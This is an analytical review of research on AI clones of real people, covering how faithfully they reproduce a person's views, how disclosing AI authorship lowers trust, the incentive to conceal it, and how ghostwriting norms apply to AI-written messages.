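Researchers at Queen Mary University of London got similar results. Their listeners took cloned voices for real ones 58 per cent of the time and correctly identified human voices 62 per cent of the time, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones Study Finds*. In both studies the listeners had never met the speakers. The London team's paper, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, suggests that a clone may be less convincing to the speaker's partner or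 close friends, who usually remember the real voice in detail, but the team didn't test this.

Brief training doesn't seem to help listeners detect fake speech, at least at first. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to fake speech after some practice, but they got no better at telling it from real speech.

### The Dennett model

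An earlier experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions, and participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer to each from a set of five. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51 per cent of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48 per cent, while ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the questions, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's.

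The experiment measured whether people could pick out Dennett's answer, not whether the model's answers agreed with his views. Readers can notice that an answer misrepresents a philosopher only if they already know what the philosopher thinks, and someone who knows an adviser's views that well has little need for a clone to explain them.

### Whether the imitation gives the person's answer

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, directly tested how faithfully a model could imitate real people. A panel of Americans had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had it answer new questions as that person, and asked the person the same questions. In 19 preregistered studies, they compared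 the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

One of the two main measures was accuracy, which depends on the gap between the twin's answer and the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, which is a miss of about a point and a half on that scale, and cruder methods did nearly as well.

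| Information the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Imitations based on hundreds of a person's own answers were only 0.002 more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of what looks like knowledge of the individual is knowledge of how people generally answer such questions.

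Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Personal data helped more on this measure, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

An example based on the management coach whose clone said "I would tell your boss today" shows what this means for a single answer. Suppose many coaches and their clones each rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that an employee should report an impossible deadline at once. The coaches' answers average 4, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.5. The clones' answers also average 4, but their standard deviation is 1, because clones tend to vary less than people.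 One clone answers 6, which is two standard deviations above the clones' average.

With a correlation of 0.2, the best estimate of what that clone's coach would answer is 4 + 0.2 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.6. The clone's answer of 6 therefore raises the estimate by only 0.6 points. It also barely reduces the uncertainty. The standard deviation around the estimate is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.2²), or about 1.47, compared with 1.5 without the clone. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of the coaches whose clones answer 6 would themselves answer below 4, and so would lean against the advice. Across all coaches, clone and coach would fall on the same side of the average about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

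Companies that sell such twins can point to better figures. An earlier study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported 85 per cent accuracy on a standard social survey. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. It doesn't show how well the model would have done with no personal data. The earlier study also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across the questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees with certain statements and rejects certain others, so a twin that always gave the most common answer would score well on that measure without using any information about its owner.

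In tests by Peng and colleagues, general progress in models did not make the imitation more faithful. They tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.23 at its best setting. More capable models have come out since, and whether they do better is an open question.

A stronger reason not to apply the figure of 0.20 to every product is that the twins had to work from survey answers, which often had little to do with the new questions. A clone of an author who has written about deadlines for twenty years can look up the relevant passage, and should do better on questions the author has already answered in print. But many people ask a clone about their own boss and their own deadline, which the author has never considered. The model then has to extrapolate, as the twins did.

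The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the same model gave without personal information than to those of their own humans. They trusted other people more than their humans did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They tended to get factual questions right even where their humans had not. They were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers correlated less with their humans' on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another. A clone of someone with unusual views is therefore likely to drift towards the model's defaults, perhaps most on the subjects where that person's views are unusual.

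### Manner and substance

Guo and colleagues use a question about films to illustrate the trade-off between fine-tuning, which is better at style, and retrieval, which is better at opinions. The fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, in the volunteer's short, casual style. The version that retrieved old messages named action and fantasy, with *The Lord of the Rings* as an example. A combination of the two answered "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar". The three replies give different accounts of the same person's taste. The combined version did best with the friends overall, though they could still tell it from the volunteer. Its result is some reason to think that style and opinions can improve together.

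More data doesn't always make an imitation more faithful. When Guo and colleagues gave their best system a longer message history, its wording came closer to the volunteer's until the history reached about eight years, then became slightly less close. They suspect that the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had since dropped. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' imitation that used only the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. He writes differently to different people, and a clone that serves thousands of strangers has no relationship with them to guide it.

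Sounding like a person is therefore no evidence that an assistant is giving that person's view. A listener who thinks "that's exactly how she talks" has noticed the vocabulary and tone, which the developer can copy without getting the advice right. This also limits what named people can vouch for. A coach who tries the clone for an hour and finds the likeness uncanny has checked how it talks, but has approved only the answers it gave in that hour.

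To claim that a clone gives the named person's opinions, a deployer would need the kind of evidence that Peng and colleagues collected. The named person would have to answer a set of new questions privately, and the deployer would compare those answers with the clone's and with those the same model produces when given no information about the person. User satisfaction doesn't show that the clone's opinions are accurate, because hardly any users know what the real person would have said.

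## Experiments and interviews on disclosure and trust

A clone that gave exactly the named person's opinion could still lose listeners, because people also react to learning that a machine wrote the words. Someone who dislikes an AI-written email may dislike the text, which may well be bland, or the fact that an AI wrote it. To separate these two effects, researchers keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its author.

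### The Wade test

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) studied a chatbot that imitated Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier. The researchers trained it on his earlier messages and tested whether his employees could tell its answers from his.

A commentator's account, *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking...*, describes how the researchers put ten real questions to both Foster and the bot. The questions came from a recent session in which new employees could ask Foster anything. The researchers then invited all 800 employees to work out who had written which answers. Of the 105 who took part, about 90 per cent had worked there for at least three years.

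Participants identified the source correctly 59 per cent of the time, somewhat better than guessing. They recognised 57 per cent of the bot's answers and 61 per cent of Foster's, attributing the other 39 per cent of his to the bot. They also rated answers they believed were the bot's as less helpful, whoever had written them. Foster therefore lost credit for some answers he had written himself, and any executive whose staff know a clone exists may have the same problem.

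This experiment can't show that the belief caused the low ratings. Employees may have guessed that the bot wrote an answer because they found it unhelpful. So Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study with a general audience, using public statements by several chief executives and answers from an AI that imitated them. This time the researchers labelled the answers, some of them falsely, so a reader's opinion of an answer could not affect its label. Readers rated the answers labelled as AI less helpful, even when an executive had written them.

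The general audience had no working relationship with the executives, and the employees chose their own labels, so neither study is conclusive about how staff react to a labelled message from their own boss. But the two results are consistent. A newer model might well bring the 59 per cent closer to chance, but that would not remove the penalty, because the penalty depends on what readers believe about the source.

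### How much trust a label costs

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, measured the penalty at Macquarie University in Sydney. Their 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, from someone called JT. The researchers then told them one of three things about who had written it, and asked them to rate JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Each message had the same wording for everyone who read it.

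| What readers learned | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT used AI to refine and present their thoughts | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Information about authorship accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, after allowing for the type of message (a partial eta squared of 0.19), which psychologists consider a large effect. It accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in how likely people were to use the information in a message when forming their own opinion. On that question, the work email's rating fell from 5.55 to 4.23 when AI was the only author. The drop was nearly as large as the one for trust, but individual answers varied more.

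For work emails, the small gap between JT writing alone and JT using AI could easily be chance. The large loss came when JT had no part in the writing. Someone who reads and approves each text that ChatGPT drafts in the Messages app is closer to the second row of the table, and someone who lets the texts go out automatically is in the third. But readers who saw the second label also learned that the thoughts were JT's, so the experiment can't show whether approving an AI's words is enough to keep a reader's trust or the sender must also supply the ideas.

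Participants thought disclosure was important, rating it 5.4 out of 7 on average. When asked how they would view a text whose author had disclosed AI help, they gave an average answer of 4.17, where 4 was neutral. Sahebi and colleagues call wanting disclosure but punishing it the "disclosure paradox". Part of the contradiction comes from the wording, because the question was about AI help, and help barely lowered JT's score in the work email. It did lower JT's score by 0.8 points in the social media post, so some people do seem to underestimate their own reaction.

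Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of disclosure across different kinds of writing in a study in Japan, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 18 texts, including an encyclopedia entry, a political speech and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants read a text and rated its supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a percentage of it, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. The stated percentage ranged from 0 to 100, although AI had written every text. The analysis covered 990 evaluations from 261 participants.

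The higher the stated percentage, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted further contact. Ratings fell most for personal letters, except on competence. Compared with writers of descriptive texts such as the encyclopedia entry, letter writers lost about a third of a point more on each trustworthiness question and about half a point more on each question about caring or likability, all on seven-point scales. One reader of the letter to a friend in hospital had wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice". Competence ratings fell less for letters than for descriptive texts, perhaps because such a letter takes no expertise.

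The readers' comments suggest that the label also changed how they saw the text. In 132 comments, readers complained about awkward style, often calling the text mechanical, although the researchers had highlighted sentences at random. Some readers who were told that AI had written 0 per cent of the text thought better of the author and praised the text's sincerity, even though no human had written it.

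Asking people the same questions before and after telling them about AI use may suggest that their answers should change, which could have exaggerated the losses. But readers in the 0 per cent group also answered twice and often reacted favourably, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. The stated percentage, the kind of text and the reader's familiarity with AI together explained only about a fifth of the variation in how much ratings changed.

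Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found a similar pattern for supervisors. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 95 per cent of respondents considered a supervisor's message professional when AI use was low, compared with 69 to 73 per cent when it was heavy. SciTechDaily reports that Cardon and Coman consider AI suitable for routine messages such as meeting reminders, but advise using it as little as possible for praise, motivation and personal feedback.

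### Labels that change little, and late discovery

Not every experiment finds that disclosure weakens a message. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in a study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. In a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, described by Scimex, a biased AI-written article influenced readers whether or not they knew that AI had written it. A disclaimer like those on real AI products had no effect, but debunking the article afterwards helped.

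These studies measured whether a text influenced its readers, while the experiments with letters and emails mostly measured what readers thought of a person. A policy argument doesn't come from a friend or boss whom the label could make look uncaring. The findings are therefore compatible, and together they raise the possibility that labeling an adviser's clone would lower the listener's opinion of the adviser but leave bad advice as influential as before. The Macquarie participants did say they would be less likely to use the information, but the researchers didn't observe whether they used it.

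*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) compared disclosing the use of AI at the start with letting readers discover it later, in an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Readers who were told at the start found the message less credible and retained 17 per cent less of its information, but they thought no worse of the institution behind it. Those who learned about the AI only afterwards trusted the institution substantially less and considered it less transparent. Readers who received no disclosure did not suspect AI.

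An institution that cares about its reputation has some reason to disclose early, but the 17 per cent is a loss for the public, since readers learned less about their health from the same text. Late discovery also doesn't upset everyone. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports that participants' reactions ranged from indifference to strong concern when they were told at the end of a study that AI had generated the personal stories they had read.

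### What workers and friends expect of a clone

Experiments with labels measure how far ratings fall but reveal little about why. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, explored the reasons at length in six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants wrote short stories about workplaces where managers had AI clones, then discussed the stories in their real roles. Because the clones were imagined, the results are informed guesses about a future workplace.

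Participants expected workers who already trusted a manager to be more open with that manager's clone than with an anonymous chatbot. One manager preferred a clone to a human deputy, because a deputy is "another person who might distort information". This preference assumes that the clone reproduces the manager's views, but the twin experiments by Peng and colleagues give good reason to doubt that. Workers also worried that they would not know whether a message came from the manager or the clone.

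The idea of a clone in a one-to-one meeting hurt workers most. They said they would take it to mean that their work was unimportant, or that they were "unworthy of their manager's time". A junior programmer pointed out that the impression people make in such meetings later gets them promoted. But the same workers saw advantages elsewhere. Some thought employees might raise concerns with a clone that they wouldn't dare raise with the boss, and one said that contacting it would feel easier than sending a cold email.

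Managers and workers each expected to take the blame for the clone's mistakes. A manager imagined coming back to find he had "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". A worker expected to be the one who "takes the fall" if she followed the clone's advice and it went wrong. Another manager feared that workers would act on the clone's instructions and the real manager would later reverse them.

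Some participants suggested limits. One manager wanted to set in advance which decisions her clone could approve and to decide the rest herself. She was comfortable with a clone "clarifying what's already there" but uneasy with it "creating new responses". The bank's clone, which read prepared remarks, is close to the first use, and a clone of Mark Zuckerberg that would answer employees' questions is close to the second. Participants also proposed a protected right to ask for a human, since a junior employee may not feel able to refuse the boss's clone.

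*Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concern about effort among friends. The researchers showed 32 social media users a workbook of ideas for clones that would, for example, comment on friends' posts or turn down invitations. People imagining themselves as a clone's owner liked the idea of keeping up with friends without being online all day. Those imagining themselves as the friend were less pleased, because they would still be making an effort while the owner was not. One said this could affect whether she wanted to continue the relationship.

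The owners accepted responsibility more readily than the managers. They all said they would step in if their clone behaved badly, and most said they would contact the other person directly. They typically blamed themselves for using the clone and its developers for building it badly. However, they were predicting how they would act in situations that had not yet happened, and the incidents they had in mind were mostly embarrassing rather than expensive.

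### Leaders' reluctance to delegate

In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026) asked whether leaders would let an AI assistant talk to their staff. They ran four preregistered studies with about 2,500 people, publishing their plans for each study before collecting the data.

In the first study, 206 American managers said how often they would have an AI assistant collect feedback from their staff instead of asking in person. On average, they would use the assistant 44 per cent of the time, which is significantly below the 50 per cent that the researchers used for comparison but shows only mild reluctance. In their written explanations, 53 per cent mentioned that using AI would fail to show care for employees, and 28 per cent mentioned losing control.

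To test whether managers just dislike delegating conversations to anyone, the researchers asked another 302 managers about sharing schedules, deadlines and similar news with their teams. Those offered a human assistant said they would use one 49 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those offered an AI assistant. The managers thought that using AI would show less care, which statistically explained part of the gap. They didn't think they would have less control with AI than with a human assistant.

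The topic made a much larger difference. In the final study, 599 people with supervisory jobs believed they were leading an online team, and chose whether to collect feedback on each of six topics themselves or leave it to AI. They gave the AI 71 per cent of operational topics, such as deadlines, and 31 per cent of sensitive ones, such as bullying. The team did not exist, but because participants thought it did, their choices are better evidence than statements about what they might do.

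Leaders and recipients seem to agree about where AI is least welcome, but another of the studies suggests that this agreement may not last. In it, 1,199 participants played the role of a manager and saw an AI-written reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm reply were willing to use the AI 32 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw a distant one. Nakano and colleagues' readers objected most to AI in this kind of personal message. As models come to sound more caring, managers may use them more in the conversations where employees most want to hear from the manager personally.

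These assistants worked on the manager's behalf without pretending to be the manager. In two of the studies, including the one with the overwhelmed employee, the researchers also said explicitly that staff would know about the assistant. The answers show how willing leaders are to delegate openly. None of the researchers asked leaders what they would do if nobody could find out.

### The incentive to conceal

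If an honest label makes speakers look less trustworthy, they have a reason to leave it out, though the risk of discovery gives them a reason to include it. Suppose a speaker loses an amount of trust L by disclosing, or D if concealment is later discovered, and the probability of discovery is p. A speaker who conceals loses p × D on average, and so loses less trust than by disclosing whenever p is less than L/D.

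JT's work email lost 1.42 points when readers learned that AI had written it alone. If later discovery took away twice as many points, a figure assumed for illustration, concealment would lose fewer points on average than disclosure as long as the chance of discovery was below one in two. If discovery took away three times as many, JT would end up near the bottom of the scale, but concealment would still lose fewer points on average when the chance was below one in three.

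People who use AI to write everyday messages probably have a low chance of being discovered. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans messages such as an emailed apology. Some readers were told that a human had written the message, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing. Molnar writes in an article for the University of Michigan that readers penalised the sender when they knew AI had written the message. Most readers who were told nothing never considered that AI might have written it, even if they used AI for their own writing. According to PsyPost, the first of the two experiments, with 647 adults, used a hypothetical email, so readers may be more alert when a message comes from someone they know.

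If people who wrote their own messages said so, readers could suspect AI use when a message didn't say who wrote it, but only if they noticed the omission and the claim were hard to fake. Most readers in Zhu and Molnar's study did not notice it, and anyone can type "I wrote this myself". Nakano and colleagues' 0 per cent label was false every time, and some readers still rewarded the author for it.

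The incentive to conceal varies with the kind of imitation. Google advertises Kim Scott's Portrait as AI, so it has nothing to gain by hiding the machine. It would have more reason to be vague about whether Scott has seen a particular answer. When a delegate writes from a friend's account, there is an incentive to hide the machine, because the recipient assumes the friend is writing and is unlikely to find out otherwise. Leaders who want to seem caring face a similar temptation. They said they would not delegate because it would fail to show care, but that reason is much weaker if employees think the boss wrote the message.

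Concealment also harms people who take no part in the decision. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing, where readers use writing to judge the writer. Giving the writers access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9 per cent less accurate at telling strong candidates from weak ones. But it made them more accurate at judging writers from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because AI removed language errors that had little to do with ability. A rule that discouraged all AI writing would lose that benefit.

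The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as people become more familiar with AI. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and sometimes even appreciative. For now, though, voluntary disclosure is likely to be least common in personal messages, where readers care most about it. This is one argument for a legal duty to disclose.

### From written messages to live conversation

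Most of this evidence comes from people who read one finished text, usually by a stranger or an invented author, and then filled in a questionnaire. Someone talking to a clone asks questions, gets answers about their own situation and may come back every day. The penalty may therefore differ in size, or even fall on a different person.

The results for letters may not apply to public clones, partly because the two replace different things. A friend who has AI write a letter has withheld one they could have written themselves. Scott could not have talked to everyone who uses her Portrait, so most users would otherwise have had no conversation with her and have less reason to feel neglected. An employee, however, loses time with the boss when the boss's clone takes over their weekly meeting. Similarly, the workshop participants accepted clones that filled gaps but resented clones that took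 over existing conversations. On this reasoning, the results for letters should apply best to delegates and managers' clones, and least to clones of famous authors.

It is also unclear how long listeners remember a disclosure. Sahebi and colleagues told participants who had written JT's text, then immediately asked them who had written it. Among those told that AI wrote it alone, 22 per cent answered incorrectly, compared with 4 per cent of those told that JT wrote it alone. A listener who hears a clone say "I" in a familiar voice for half an hour has many more chances to forget a notice on the opening screen, but these studies did not test whether listeners do forget it.

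The best available evidence on live conversation comes from Liu and colleagues. Six of their participants each supplied 100 messages for a clone built on GPT-4. Three friends of each participant then chatted with that person's clone for five minutes, knowing it was a clone. Some friends said their impressions of the clone would carry over to its owner, while others deliberately kept the two apart. Disclosure therefore didn't stop everyone from judging the owner by the clone's behaviour.

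The conversations also let friends catch errors that a single message might have hidden. One friend asked a clone for the worst film it had ever seen, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew that the clone's owner had never seen it and trusted the clone less after that. Others found their friends' clones too enthusiastic, and one compared the experience to being "catfished", or deceived by a fake online identity. The study can show how trust breaks down, but it can't show how often this happens because it had only 18 friends, no comparison group and very short chats.

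Friends noticed these mistakes because they knew the person. Participants thought they would be more likely to accept a clone's account of someone they did not know well. They also said they would usually not tell the owner about a mistake unless it was serious and they were close to the owner. The owners' promise to put things right is therefore weakest for public clones, because most of their listeners are strangers, who are the least likely to recognise a false answer or to report it to the owner if they do.

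## Ghostwriting norms and where they stop working

Hidden authorship is much older than AI. People accept it when a president reads out a speech written by an aide, but a professor who signs a drug company's article about its own drug commits a serious breach of scientific ethics. Both put their names to someone else's words, so the objection can't be to hidden authorship alone. The reasons for treating the two cases differently also help to show which uses of AI are acceptable.

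### What different professions allow

Political speechwriting is the most widely accepted case. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) dates the White House job to the 1920s, when Judson Welliver wrote for Warren Harding, though Alexander Hamilton had ghostwritten George Washington's Farewell Address long before. In Goffman's terms, according to *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, speechwriters are authors but neither animators nor principals. The politician who delivers the speech fills those roles, and having to say the words aloud gives even a careless speaker a last chance to object. During the 1920 campaign, Harding realized while giving a speech that he disagreed with it, and told the audience he hadn't written it or seen it before.

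Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* quotes the media blogger Dan Kennedy, who complained that the *Boston Globe* had not done enough to make sure four Senate candidates wrote their own opinion pieces. Kennedy accepted speechwriters, partly because candidates have to speak the words. A ghostwritten article has no such safeguard, because the candidate might never see it.

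Executives have long signed letters that their assistants drafted. Ghostwritten executive blogs cause more argument, because a blog is supposed to give readers personal contact with its author. Ghostwritten celebrity memoirs cause less argument than these blogs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, list the marketing value of a famous name among the reasons for ghostwriting, along with lack of time and skill. Someone who buys a footballer's memoir mostly wants to know what happened to the footballer, and the book provides that if the footballer told the ghostwriter the truth and checked the result.

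Medical journals are much stricter. Under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, as Draxler and colleagues summarise them, authors must have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data. They must also have drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for all of it. A professor who had no part in the research would not qualify, even after reading a company's finished article closely, revising it and agreeing with every word. Doctors who read the article assume that the people named on it know first-hand how the study went, which the professor can't learn by approving the text.

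The American Bar Association came to accept hidden help with documents as serious as court papers. *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), its Formal Opinion 07-446, allows lawyers to draft papers for people who represent themselves, without anyone telling the judge. Critics had objected that judges read such people's papers leniently, so a hidden lawyer could win leniency meant for amateurs. The association's ethics committee replied that judges can recognize good legal drafting and then have no reason to be lenient, while bad drafting gives no advantage. It decided that the lawyer's help was not material to the merits of the case. It also decided that the lawyer's silence was not dishonest, unless the client claimed to have had no legal help and the claim could be attributed to the lawyer.

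Other authorities disagreed. In 1978 the association itself had said that the court should learn of a lawyer's help, though not the lawyer's name. By 2007 Colorado also required the lawyer's name and registration number. AI weakens the committee's argument that a judge can recognise a lawyer's help from good drafting, because a chatbot can now write fluent, well-organised papers for someone with no lawyer. The committee's other point still holds, because a claim that lacks an essential fact should fail no matter who wrote it.

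### Bormann's case against ghostwritten speeches

The speech scholar Ernest Bormann, the best-known critic of ghostwriting, called the practice "unethical and deceitful" in a 1961 article that Świątczak-Wasilewska quotes. An audience judges speakers partly by what they say and how well they say it. If a ghostwriter supplied the knowledge and the phrasing, Bormann argued, the speech does not represent the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". He considered this deception akin to plagiarism. A ghostwriter, unlike a plagiarist's victim, has agreed to the arrangement and usually gets paid, but this does not make the speech less deceptive to the audience.

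Świątczak-Wasilewska takes three common assumptions in favour of ghostwriting from a 1992 article by Matthew Seeger: executives are too busy to write speeches, hiring a writer is much like hiring an accountant or an engineer, and the audience knows that the speaker had help. Being busy explains why executives need writers, but not why they should keep quiet about them. One business speechwriter told Świątczak-Wasilewska that clients hire a writer for the same reason they would hire a surgeon to remove a gall bladder. The comparison with other experts doesn't justify keeping quiet either, because patients don't imply that they performed their own surgery.

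The defence therefore depends mainly on what the audience knows. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* tells a story about Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter. When someone asked him whether he had written the line that begins "ask not what your country can do for you", Sorensen replied, "Ask not". The audience laughed because everyone understood both the ghostwriting arrangement and his duty to be discreet about it.

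But general knowledge that politicians use speechwriters may not be enough. Świątczak-Wasilewska also cites Tarver, a writer on the profession, who observed that most speeches would be much less effective if the speaker ended by thanking the speechwriter. Listeners who had the speechwriter in mind all along would learn nothing new from the thanks, so perhaps people stop thinking about speechwriters once a good speech begins.

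Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed 20 speechwriters, including several who wrote for European governments. Most of them rejected Bormann's argument, and one who had worked for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". Since they make their living from speechwriting, that is weak evidence that he was wrong. Their own worries are more useful. Some objected to writing for a speaker they hardly worked with, or to speakers delivering texts written by lobbyists. One described "hours and hours of dialogue" with a speaker who would tell him if a draft was wrong. So even speechwriters think the message should be the speaker's own. *Ghostwritten speeches*, which calls the ethical question relatively narrow, also treats ghostwriting as both a relationship and a source of text.

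### What readers of ghostwritten blogs expect

Surveys about blogs have tested whether audiences expect a ghostwriter. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?*, first surveyed 291 members of the Public Relations Society of America. An undisclosed ghostwriter was acceptable to 71.1 per cent if the executive supplied the ideas and approved the post, and unacceptable to 20.7 per cent. When another question left out those two conditions and asked whether disclosure should be standard practice, 37.1 per cent said yes and 40.9 per cent said no.

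Practice didn't always meet the conditions. Sixty-five respondents worked with executive blogs that the named author did not write. Of these, 84.6 per cent said the executive always approved the content, but only 27.7 per cent said the ideas always came from the executive. The group is small, but the figures suggest that executives approve posts more reliably than they supply the ideas for them.

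In *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, Gallicano, Cho and Bivins then asked 1,518 American blog readers similar questions, again specifying that the named author supplied the ideas and approved the text.

| Type of blog | Readers surveyed | Think ghostwriting is common | Accept it | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 507 | 57.2% | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| Politician's | 510 | 52.1% | 33.9% | 44.5% |
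| Nonprofit | 501 | 34.2% | 35.5% | 46.6% |

The researchers interpreted the answers using a test from the ethics of photo editing, under which an altered picture deceives nobody if viewers expect alteration. They concluded that ghostwriting is ethical on corporate and political blogs, where most readers expect it, but not on nonprofit ones. However, they advised against undisclosed ghostwriting on all three kinds of blog because so many readers disapproved.

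The conclusion about corporate blogs is generous given the evidence. About 43 per cent of corporate readers did not say that ghostwriting was common. Those who did may still not have suspected it in a particular blog they were reading, just as Zhu and Molnar's readers rarely suspected AI unless someone mentioned it.

The surveys show that people can expect a practice without approving of it. On corporate blogs, 64.1 per cent of readers thought it common for staff to write the executive's replies to comments, but only 40.1 per cent accepted it. Employees seem to feel much the same about their own chief executives. According to the University of Florida's *Employee Perceptions of CEO Ghost Posting*, most employees in a study by Rita Men and Patrick Thelen believed that other people commonly write CEOs' social media posts. They found this acceptable with a clear disclosure and were less tolerant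 without one.

### When hidden help is acceptable

Whether people accept ghostwriting seems to depend on three conditions. The named person reads the words, agrees with them and is willing to answer for them. The audience expects that the person had help. And nobody relies on authorship as proof of skill, care or first-hand knowledge that the named person did not contribute.

How much each condition matters depends on the case. Judges may not expect a hidden lawyer, but the American Bar Association thought this hardly mattered because the ruling should not depend on who drafted the papers. The last condition matters most for a medical article, and careful reading cannot make up for failing it. Bormann thought political speeches fail it too, since voters use them to judge a candidate's ability. His critics can reply that a speech still shows which policies a candidate will defend in public,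 and voters may care more about that than about who wrote it.

A text message that an AI drafts and a person approves can meet all three conditions. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to text a friend and offer some evenings for dinner, then reads and approves the draft. The user has adopted the message, and the friend relies on it only for the dates. Whether the friend expected AI to be involved makes little difference.

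A condolence letter can go through the same steps and still fail. The sender may read every line and mean it, but the recipient is likely to take the letter as a sign that the sender made the effort to write it. Nakano and colleagues found that readers marked authors down most for using AI in personal letters. A job applicant's covering letter has a similar problem if the employer treats it as a sample of the applicant's writing. Approving a message makes the sender answerable for it, but doesn't make it evidence of the sender's effort or skill in writing if another person or a machine drafted it.

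Expectations may change. In the survey of public relations practitioners, those who thought ghost blogging was common were more likely to accept it. If AI-written condolences become common, recipients will presumably expect them and fewer will feel deceived. But a possible future change in expectations doesn't excuse people who send them now.

Approval also requires reading. The literacy scholar Deborah Brandt (2014) describes millions of Americans who spend at least half their working day writing, which leaves them less time and appetite for reading. When an AI drafts some of that text, the user's main job becomes reading and checking it. Someone who clicks approve on forty drafts without reading them has not adopted any of them in a useful sense.

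### Signing AI text without feeling that it is one's own

People also put their names to AI text that they don't regard as theirs. In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to each produce four postcards as if they were visiting New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose one of three AI drafts for another, and took the single AI draft they were given for the last. They then posted the cards on a website, where they could type anything in the author field.

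Participants leaned towards the AI when asked who the text should belong to, for all three kinds of AI-written card. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference, though with 15 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one. People felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they accepted it whole, but they did not feel significantly more ownership. Requiring users to change a few words before they sign would therefore probably not make a text feel like theirs.

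In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a menu. Each received two cards written by AI, one of which was presented as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha. 71 people credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the test statistic they give, 31.92, is impossible because these counts allow a maximum of 8. It is therefore uncertain whether people credit a human more readily than an AI.

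Fewer than a quarter of participants credited the AI in the study where they had to think of doing so themselves, compared with about three quarters in the study where a menu listed the option. The studies differed in other ways too, but companies that want honest labels could start by adding an option to credit the AI to their forms.

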